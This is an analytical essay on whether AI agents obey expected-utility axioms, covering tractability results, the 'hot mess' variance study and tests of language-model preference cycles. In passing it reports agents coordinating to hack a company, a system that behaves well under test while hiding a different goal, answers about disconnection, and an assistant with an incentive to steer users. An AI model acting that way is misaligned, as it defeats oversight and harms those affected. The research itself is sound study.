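Slightly richer preferences are tractable if the items differ. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. The value of each purchase depends on the location but not directly on the other purchase, so she can work out the best purchases for each location and then compare the locations.

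To generalize this, Camara draws a graph with a point for each decision and a line between any two decisions whose effects on utility can't be separated. The utility function must be what he calls Hadwiger separable, which means that the graph's Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The Hadwiger number is the number of points in the largest fully connected network that one can make by deleting parts of the graph and merging neighbouring points. Hadwiger separability excludes many ordinary preferences, including any that give diminishing value to extra total wealth. The proof relies on a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

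### When breaking the axioms pays

An agent with intractable preferences could replace them with simpler ones and remain coherent. A calculation adapted from Camara's proof shows how much worse its choices might then be, judged by its original preferences.

Suppose an agent has 98 investments that all depend on one raffle with 100 tickets. For investment 1, it can choose to receive $1 if ticket 1 wins, or $1 if ticket 99 or 100 wins. For investment 2, it can choose to receive $1 if ticket 2 wins, or $1 if ticket 99 or 100 wins, and so on through investment 98. Its utility is the square root of its total winnings.

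| Choices | Winnings | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets 99 and 100 for every investment | 2% chance of $98 | 0.198 |
| A different single ticket for every investment | 98% chance of $1 | 0.98 |
| Tickets 99 and 100 for one investment, and single tickets for the rest | 99% chance of $1 | 0.99 |

If the agent judges each investment alone, it always takes tickets 99 and 100, because two tickets are better than one. Its choices are coherent, but it gets only a fifth of the best possible expected utility. With 9,998 investments and 10,000 tickets, it would get a fiftieth.

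A simple shortcut does much better. The agent goes through the investments in order, each time choosing what is best given its earlier choices, as if no more decisions were coming. It first takes tickets 99 and 100. Taking them again for investment 2 would add only 0.0083 to its expected utility, because it would win the second dollar only when it also won the first. Ticket 2 adds 0.01, so the agent takes that instead. It continues this way and reaches an expected utility of 0.99.

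Camara proves that this "greedy" method always achieves at least half the best possible result for a large class of utility functions, including the square root of total winnings. The method breaks continuity because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. He also proves, assuming another standard conjecture, that no coherent and tractable agent can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result for the square-root function as the number of decisions grows. He calls this a trilemma because, for many goals, an agent can be any two of coherent, tractable and close to optimal, but not all three.

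A simple construction also improves on any tractable, coherent agent with such a goal. A new agent works out what the coherent agent and the greedy method would each choose, then takes whichever choice has the higher expected utility. Across all menus of independent decisions, it never does worse than the coherent agent by the original goal, and it sometimes does better. This reverses the usual coherence argument, because here the coherent agent follows a dominated strategy.

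The raffle is artificial, but a business can face the same problem. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes an insurance company whose contracts may all depend on the severity of one wildfire season. A company that judged each contract alone could end up owing money to all its clients at once. Camara suggests that, because judging decisions in isolation is so naive, sophisticated agents may be especially likely to look irrational to an outsider.

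These results cover all possible menus as the number of decisions grows, so an agent could still choose perfectly from any fixed list of menus by memorizing the answers. They also assume that the agent must make the best choice every time. *Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2023) describes a program that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A busy agent might stop it after a minute and settle for something reasonable. Camara agrees that this may be sensible, but the agent is no longer coherent, since it chooses badly 1% of the time. Expected-utility maximization would still be an excellent model for forecasting its behaviour.

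### What could replace full consistency

If no real agent can be fully consistent, we need another standard for judging how well an agent reasons. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed one for beliefs in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Their standard requires only that no trader who uses a fast method can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, whereas a Dutch book argument rules out every guaranteed profit at the agent's expense.

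For example, a perfectly consistent agent would already be certain whether some extremely remote digit of π is 7, because the answer follows from the definition of π. A logical inductor, their term for an agent that meets their standard, will learn to give such claims a probability of about 10%, unless some fast method predicts the digits better. At any given time, its probabilities may contradict one another. They become fully consistent only in the limit, as its thinking time grows without end. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a program can meet this standard, but theirs is far too slow to use. The standard also doesn't limit how long the agent can keep making serious mistakes.

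Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent must keep testing every hypothesis it can compute quickly, and must follow those whose recommended options yield at least the predicted reward. If a hypothesis repeatedly predicts $10 for an option that pays $2, the agent learns to ignore it.

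Both theories give some support to the idea that capable agents tend towards coherence. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that their agent learns to value a lottery at its expected reward, as an expected-reward maximizer would. But this learning takes long experience, and someone with more computing power could exploit the agent in the meantime. The agent also never has to be consistent about every choice at once.

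*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises three objections to analysing advanced AI through expected utility theory, one of them based on the limits on computation. First, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from Thornley's and Petersen's defence of incomplete preferences that rationality doesn't require the axioms, though Thornley takes no position on that question. Second, they argue that even if rationality did require coherence, Camara's results show that an agent with limited computation might do better without it. Third, like AI Impacts and Bales, they argue that we could learn little from the theory alone about what an AI will do, even if computation were unlimited. They also cite work suggesting that competitive markets can protect agents who don't maximize expected utility, and that evolution can preserve the preferences of such agents.

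They would rather study how developers train AI systems, which kinds of AI are likely to succeed in a market or under natural selection, and what limited resources allow a system to compute. They consider the last topic neglected.

The objection from computation is the strongest of the three, because it applies even to agents that can rank every option and whose outcomes we have already specified. Expected utility theory can still be useful for prediction, though. A chess program cannot compute the best move in most positions, but the prediction that it will play to win is likely to be right.

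### Whether more computing power closes the gap

One could reply that advanced AI will have far more computing power than we do, and should therefore come closer to the ideal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such systems might have enough resources to solve every problem that matters in practice.

The reply is right for a fixed problem. Computers play noughts and crosses perfectly, and they have tables of perfect play for chess endings with up to seven pieces. A machine that faced only problems of human size could therefore become very consistent about them.

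But a more powerful mind may also take on bigger problems. If Cherniak's imaginary machine were a trillion times faster, it could handle only about 40 more beliefs, because each additional belief doubles the work. A mind that knew twice as much would need vastly more computing power to check all its beliefs this way. Its plans may also get longer and involve more choices. The hardest part may be predicting other machines, because simulating a rival as complex as the mind itself could take all its computing power. If both double in size, neither gets any closer to predicting the other.

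More power can therefore make a mind better at everything it does without making all its thinking consistent. It would probably be most consistent where mistakes do the most harm and the problem is small enough to solve. Yudkowsky may often be right that we wouldn't notice the remaining failures, but shortcuts can have visible effects. The greedy method's choices can depend on the order of decisions, so an observer could give a machine the same small set of decisions in two different orders and compare the results. This test would miss a machine that used exact methods on small problems and shortcuts only on large ones.

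### Minds with no fixed order of ends

A mind with unlimited computing power could still break the axioms if it had no fixed ordering of ends. Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity* (satori is the Zen Buddhist term for awakening), describes an artificial mind that might seem to be of this kind. Shanahan argues that evolution gave humans a deep sense of a self that is separate from the world and must survive, and that this sense limits our thinking, but an AI need not inherit it.

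Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that repeatedly split in two and merge. He gives them stable periods between these events, long enough to complete a train of thought. They could investigate the world as scientists do, but they might have little use for the idea of a lasting "I", and wouldn't worry about surviving. Copying and merging memories should be easier for software than for animals. Shanahan sees no reason to expect an AI of this kind to want to reproduce or improve itself, so it might never build a more intelligent successor.

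This is an argument about the self, and Shanahan doesn't claim that the AI's ends would be unranked. An expected-utility maximizer doesn't need a sense of self either. The paperclip maximizer could value its own survival only as a way to get more paperclips. Shanahan also suggests that advanced thought requires many parallel processes to work together with a "unity of purpose", which sounds more like an argument for coherence than against it. And he expects a conscious being that can reflect on its suffering to want to escape it, so such a being would have at least one end.

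He is also cautious about the forecast. The change he describes isn't tied to a level of intelligence, so it might come only after machines have built much smarter successors. Other powerful AIs might never go through it. He says he aims to widen the discussion, not to make empirical predictions.

Merging might also cause inconsistency in a way he doesn't discuss. If two minds with different goals became one, the merged mind might have no preference wherever those goals conflict, like John and David with their pizza. If three minds merged and settled disagreements by majority vote, the result could have the same cycle as Bales's company board. But a merged mind could also adopt a compromise that ranks everything, so merging alone doesn't show that its ends would stay unranked.

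A mind can know what it wants without knowing what its actions will lead to. Someone who searches for alien life may find nothing, win a Nobel Prize or provoke an invasion. The searcher would rank these outcomes very differently, but may have no idea how likely each one is. A superhuman researcher would face choices like this constantly, which suggests another argument that perhaps it couldn't keep its options in a fixed order. But an expected-utility maximizer can assign rough probabilities to the results and revise them later, and it can value the knowledge it gains for its own sake. If the researcher can't assign even rough probabilities, some of its options may stay unranked, but it could still have a complete ranking of the final outcomes.

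A superhuman reasoner might also keep changing its mind about what is worth wanting, a question that expected utility theory leaves open. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct many of their preferences when they need them, by weighing reasons and values that have no common scale. They are describing people rather than proposing a design for AI, but an artificial mind could work similarly.

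However, an agent whose goals change can still have a fixed preference ordering. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes an assistant that gets a new task with every instruction and earns a reward for completing it. If the assistant cares about its total reward across all tasks, it has a single utility function, even though it may appear to have no lasting goal. It then has an incentive to persuade its users to give it easier instructions.

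A mind whose goals really changed would also have a practical problem. If it preferred A on Monday, B on Tuesday and A again on Wednesday, it could pay for a swap every day. If it foresaw this, it might keep both options open or commit itself to one. It would then have a settled way of dealing with its own changes of mind, though not necessarily a complete ranking of everything it might come to want.

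## The case that failures grow more erratic as tasks get harder

A mind whose goals change may still pursue each one steadily, but a mind could also make mistakes that serve no goal and vary each time it tries the same task. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, suspects that agents tend to behave less coherently the more intelligent they are. He calls this the "hot mess" hypothesis.

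He started from people, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet but still pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He had the same impression of language models. He says that when one does something unexpected, it is almost never because it has a clear goal of its own. The behaviour is usually badly thought out, and a small change to the prompt's wording can alter it. He also argues that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones, so it should be harder to make a very intelligent system pursue only a single goal.

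### A survey of animals, people, companies and machines

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with the help of 14 people he knew, who all had a PhD or were studying for one. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked.) He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities by both qualities, so a rater's views about how the two are related couldn't affect the result.

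Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models, the entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence. The raters also judged the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence.

The disagreement isn't surprising, because they had to judge several things in one question: how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a self-undermining mess. A company with a thousand products has more complicated aims than a thermostat, but it may not be undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein raises a similar worry, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and we may just understand less of what crows do.

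The choice of organizations could also have created a pattern. If an organization can become well known by being either clever or single-minded, those that are neither won't appear on anyone's list. Among the rest, the cleverer ones will then tend to seem less single-minded, even if the two traits are unrelated in general. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment with suggestive results, which seems right.

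### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of opinions in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They ran the same model many times on questions with known answers and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average.

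Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when all its error comes from variation between attempts. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

Suppose three models each answer a multiple-choice question with four options 30 times, and the right answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure error as the squared distance from the numbers for A. A right answer then has an error of 0, and a wrong answer has an error of 2.

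| Answers in 30 attempts | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D ten times each | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A 27 times, B three times | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but the second varies its answers, so a third of its error is variance. The rest is bias, because its average answer gives no weight to A. The third model is by far the best, yet it has the highest error-incoherence because it makes mistakes only occasionally. A very reliable system can therefore have a high score.

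Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They collected at least 30 answers to each question. Some questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and others from MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, the models had to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests checked the results. The models also answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

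On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the sample questions in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to these examples. They let the leading models give a probability for each option instead of picking one. Their main multiple-choice results use a different distance measure than the table does, but they found the same general pattern with both.

### Longer reasoning

These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of this reasoning and found that errors were more erratic on questions where it was longer. On SWE-bench, errors became more erratic as the number of actions grew. The increase was steepest for o3-mini, whose errors were the least erratic at the start, while o4-mini's errors started out more erratic and increased less. The Qwen3 models followed almost the same curve whatever their size, although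 the larger ones got more answers right.

On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest. They also removed the options from the safety questions and let the models answer freely. They then measured only how much the answers differed in meaning, because there was no fixed target from which to measure bias. These differences also increased with the length of the reasoning, with a few exceptions.

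Models reason longer about harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more erratic. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

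This controls well for differences between questions, but another explanation remains. A question may have one wrong answer that follows from an obvious slip and two others that take a long argument to reach. Short attempts would then produce one wrong answer and long attempts would produce several, whichever model answered. The link between length and erratic errors seems solid, but the comparison can't show that longer reasoning causes them.

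A further experiment suggests that longer reasoning may not itself make errors more erratic. Developers can allow or encourage a model to reason for longer by giving it a larger reasoning budget. Larger budgets improved accuracy and made errors slightly less erratic for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra budget may help a model go back and correct its mistakes. If so, an unusually long attempt may often be a sign that the model is already having difficulty. But the effect of the budget was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

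They also tried ensembling, which means averaging several answers to the same question. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. For the third model in the table, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to less than 0.006 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to about 0.22. Ensembling only works if the task can be repeated, which rules it out for an agent that has already done something irreversible, such as deleting a customer's files.

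### Larger models

The hot mess hypothesis is about intelligence, so comparing smaller and larger models tests it more directly. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easy questions, larger models' errors were less erratic. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy.

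The share of error due to variance can rise in larger models even when their variance falls. If squared bias falls from 0.6 to 0.2 while variance falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the total error halves, but the share due to variance rises from 40% to 60%. Something like this happened on the hardest questions, where the larger models reduced bias faster than variance.

The researchers repeated the test with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, Gemma 3's errors tended to become more erratic as the models got larger, but Llama 3's did not. On the four easier groups of questions, Gemma 3's errors became less erratic as the models got larger.

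Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with its own output determining its position. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

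It is hard to say what this implies about advanced AI. Each network always chose its most probable output, so the variance came from different starting points, not repeated attempts at the same problem. The small networks also missed the bottom because they couldn't calculate the steps well enough, which is a different kind of bias from a capable system that deliberately heads somewhere else.

In a summary of the research, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and the incoherence of errors, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding. They still expect future systems to fail erratically, because more capable models will take on longer and harder tasks. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy for the next, and on easy tasks larger models made less erratic errors. The forecast therefore depends on whether the tasks people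 give AI become harder faster than AI becomes more capable.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

Error-incoherence doesn't measure whether a model satisfies the axioms. Testing that takes different experiments. An agent that accepted the same losing cycle of trades every time would violate transitivity with no variance, and an agent with consistent preferences could still sometimes press the wrong button. The conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", which critics complained invited confusion with the word's ordinary meaning. The later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

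Another complaint is that the measure ignores how large the error is, which is why the most accurate model in the table has the highest score. Hägele and colleagues chose a relative measure so they could study what kind of errors a model makes separately from how many it makes.

The measure also does not capture consistency within a single attempt. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined how a small model with 1.5 billion parameters reasoned through competition mathematics. Errors often began early and then grew through steps that made sense locally. Two attempts could therefore end in different wrong answers even though each followed sensibly from its own first mistake.

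Several types of failure can produce the same variance. An agent may read an important warning and lose track of it during a long task. It may never look for the warning, although one question would have revealed it. Or it may take the warning into account and still choose badly. One critic suggested two experiments to separate these types. Repeating the warning just before the decision should prevent the first, and giving the agent an explicit way to ask for information should prevent the second. The experiments would be useful because each type needs a different remedy.

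Erratic results may have a common cause. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorted 12,712 failures in 800 analyses by AI research agents into 45 patterns. The most common, "uncorrected self-awareness", occurs when agents check their own work, and it appeared in 660 of the analyses. Such a common weakness could still lead to a different wrong result each time, because an agent that is bad at correcting its mistakes will let through whichever ones it happens to make.

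Failures on hard tasks can also be quite regular. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs with four models. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions on a task, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% when it used four or more. But of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, 52 were marked wrong, and most of these were real cases of a model committing to a wrong answer. The study counted sequences of actions instead of splitting the error, so it doesn't directly contradict Hägele and colleagues.

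Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which makes it difficult to apply to open-ended or hidden goals. They didn't test why longer tasks go with more erratic errors. They suggest that small variations build up from step to step unless something corrects them, and that developers have to work hard to make a language model steer towards any fixed goal.

They also make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives. A model can be biased because it fails to pursue the objective it was trained on, or because its developers chose the wrong objective. The researchers believe their tasks involved no meaningful bias of the second kind. If developers did reward the wrong thing, a more capable system would pursue it more accurately. Variance and the first kind of bias would shrink, and the remaining error would be almost entirely consistent.

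### Longer tasks since 2025

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and later models can complete much longer tasks. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the length was about three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May, Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR gave a similar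 caution about that estimate.

A model can complete some long tasks without being reliable at them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier set of tasks. The model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its success rate reached 80% only when tasks were as short as 27 minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that we can't judge reliability from a test that requires only 50% success.

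Erratic agents may also do better on METR's tasks than they would in ordinary work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other agents and that very few punish mistakes. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research. So the growth in task length is good evidence that models can keep working towards a given end for longer, but not that they do so dependably or in every setting.

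METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds evidence from outside the tests. It concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated over several days to hack the company Hugging Face.

### Whether an erratic agent can pursue a goal

An agent can pursue a goal competently even if a high share of its errors are erratic, as long as it rarely makes errors or can recover from them. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each. If any mistake is fatal, it will finish the task about 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it will finish about 90% of the time, even if the remaining mistakes are completely random. We can therefore infer from success on long tasks that an agent makes few uncorrected mistakes, but not whether those mistakes follow a pattern.

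An agent can also vary the details of how it works without failing more often. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents that use software tools. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87 out of 1, but the details they entered into those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. Agents succeeded 90.2% of the time when their choice and order of tools were highly consistent, compared with 61.2% when consistency was low. Variation in the details had no significant link with success.

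Sohl-Dickstein allowed for something similar in 2023, suggesting that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grew fourfold while this fraction halved, effective capability would double. The hot mess hypothesis could therefore be true even if more intelligent systems were better at achieving their goals.

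It would be more serious if an agent's goal itself varied, as with the two drivers who keep taking over the car from each other. Error-incoherence can't distinguish a varying goal from a steady one carried out carelessly. One could learn more by blocking an agent's usual route and watching what it does. An agent with a steady goal should look for another way to the same result on most attempts, even if it takes a different route each time.

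The results count against the idea that the 2025 models failed on long tasks by steadily pursuing some wrong answer. If they had, their errors would have been mostly bias, and often they were mostly variance. But this applies only to the goals that the models pursued during the tests. A system that behaved well whenever it was tested and saved a different goal for later would make only its ordinary mistakes in the tests, so its error-incoherence could be close to 1.

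## Whether today's language models obey the axioms

Researchers test whether language models obey the axioms by giving them thousands of choices and checking whether the answers are consistent with one another, because error-incoherence can't show whether they do. The results seem to conflict. One study found hardly any preference cycles in the largest models, while two later studies found that models failed about 40% of the tests.

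### Turning answers into a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In a method called forced choice, they showed a model two of these at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Because a model's answers can vary, they asked each question several times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

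They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Their method gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

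With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. The researchers began with a random selection, then concentrated on outcomes they had seldom compared and pairs with similar fitted utilities. They checked the fitted utilities by using them to predict choices they had held back. Circular preferences would fit badly, because no utility function can represent them.

Researchers can sometimes avoid asking the same question many times. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and converting the scores into probabilities. If researchers can access these probabilities, they can read off the probability of "A" and of "B" from a single run.

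### What a forced choice can hide

Suppose a model always picks the first option. If researchers present each pair of outcomes in both orders and average the results, each outcome wins half the time, and the model looks indifferent between a kayak and the end of world poverty. Averaging stops the bias from favouring either outcome, but it also hides that the model's choices depend on the order of the options, which is irrelevant.

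Forced choice can hide preferential gaps too, because the model can't answer that it is unable to compare the options. When it can't compare them, it might split its answers evenly, as an indifferent model would, or always follow an arbitrary habit and look decisive. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness and found that it increased with model size. But completeness allows indifference, so an agent can satisfy it without being decisive. The researchers acknowledge that decisive answers could still be random arrangements.

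*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) defines completeness as the probability that the model answers with one of the options on the menu. This checks whether the model follows instructions, and a model with many gaps in its preferences could get a perfect score. Neither measure therefore shows whether models have the gaps that Thornley defends.

### Larger models and fewer cycles

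Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 openly available models and five proprietary ones. They sampled sets of three outcomes and checked whether each model's preferences among them formed a cycle. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Utilities fitted to a model's choices also predicted those choices more accurately in larger models. A simple statistical model could estimate these utilities from a language model's internal activity, which suggests that the language model represents something like utility and doesn't only behave as if it did.

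The researchers also tested whether models value gambles as an expected-utility maximizer would. For such an agent, the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing is halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing. Larger models came closer to this standard, both when the question gave the probabilities and when the model had to judge them itself, as when predicting who would win an election.

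This is substantial evidence that coherence increased with scale in the models of that time, including GPT-4o. But even a 1% rate would mean over 200,000 cycles among 500 outcomes, because there are more than 20 million ways to choose three of them.

One result also suggests that more capable models can be less consistent in choices between earlier and later rewards. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. More capable models fitted this pattern more closely. An agent that discounts this way may plan to wait for the larger of two distant rewards, then take the smaller one when it becomes available.

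Coherent choices can also be objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

### Making an outcome better by degrees

A utility function that fits a model's preferences over one list of outcomes might not predict its preferences over new ones well. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote six variations of each, three more desirable and three less. For example, the seven versions of one outcome could be new drugs, ranging from one that slightly eases a symptom to one that cures the disease. If a model prefers the fourth drug to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer the fifth drug to that outcome.

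They compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, with half the trials in each order. This gave each model 3,000 sequences of seven win rates. A sequence passed only if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved. Across 16 model versions, an average of 59.5% of sequences passed.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A model might therefore have cyclic preferences, preferring the fifth step to the fourth, the fourth to a holiday, and the holiday to the fifth.

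This test is much harder to pass than the search for cycles among three outcomes. Each sequence has six steps up, and a single reversal makes the sequence fail. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a reversal, only about 61% of sequences would pass. Some reversals don't create a cycle. If the win rate falls from 90% to 80%, the sequence fails even though the model still prefers both options to the other outcome.

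Random noise is a less likely explanation. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero, so repeated trials should mostly agree. However, at this setting a model leaning 51% towards one option gives the same answer as one leaning 99%, which makes slight preferences look strong.

They tested six models, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table shows how many sequences passed and how many showed a statistically reliable trend as the outcome improved.

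| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Reliable trend, no reasoning | Reliable trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

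Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. This may be because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suspect makes the small models more coherent. The small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 passed 60% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

Reasoning improved the pass rate in five of the six models, but some may have passed more often because they responded less to differences between the steps. A model that always chose the holiday, for example, would pass every sequence involving it, because a win rate of zero never falls. Reasoning reduced the share of reliable trends in all six models, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had both the highest pass rate and the fewest reliable trends. Responding less to the steps could be sensible where the other outcome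 is far more important, but it isn't evidence of a finely ordered set of values.

### When reasoning helps

Tak and colleagues tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly. They found widespread violations, but models that reasoned before answering complied more often, and this held across model sizes and developers. They conclude that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rationality, and that there is no sound basis for using such models to make economic decisions.

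One explanation is that reasoning gives a model time to calculate. When the researchers offered a small Qwen3 model a sure payment or a gamble, and gave it no other goal, it nearly always took the option with the higher average payment. A model that follows this rule satisfies the axioms for money and can work out the answer the same way every time. But the Qwen3 model still strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, like the people who bet on Ellsberg's urn.

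Reasoning should then help less where there is nothing to calculate. The ladders partly support this. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, longer reasoning might not resolve them.

Buchanan and Foster show that models can be quite consistent without reasoning if the choice is simple enough. They asked 12 models to choose between financial portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies. The models had to answer with a single token. Their choices were transitive in nearly every case. They also almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and passed through a point of indifference as a portfolio gradually improved.

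The researchers described these choices with a simple formula:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. An agent should choose the safer one if its β is above about 1.67. All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so someone who switched developers could end up with a different portfolio.

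The models did worse when irrelevant features of the menu changed. Moving an option to a different position could change how much a model valued it, though a consistent model should choose "A" and "B" equally often when both refer to the same portfolio. Adding a third portfolio clearly worse than the other two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other. These effects rarely changed the order of the models' preferences, so they matter mainly when two options are nearly equal.

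The independence axiom concerns what two *lotteries* have in common, so this sensitivity to the menu doesn't violate it. The study therefore doesn't show whether these models would make the Allais choices. It also tested a narrow kind of decision, where comparing two numbers is enough to rank all the options.

### Moral choices and misleading averages

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, studied a harder kind of choice by showing models two moral violations at a time, such as an act of disloyalty and an act that caused emotional harm, and asking which was worse. The violations covered seven kinds and six levels of severity, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders. Testing five models produced 60 complete sets of choices. None of the models reasoned before answering.

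In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking. Choosing at random for every pair would produce a single ranking in about one set in 400. But when the researchers required at least 90% confidence in every pair, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

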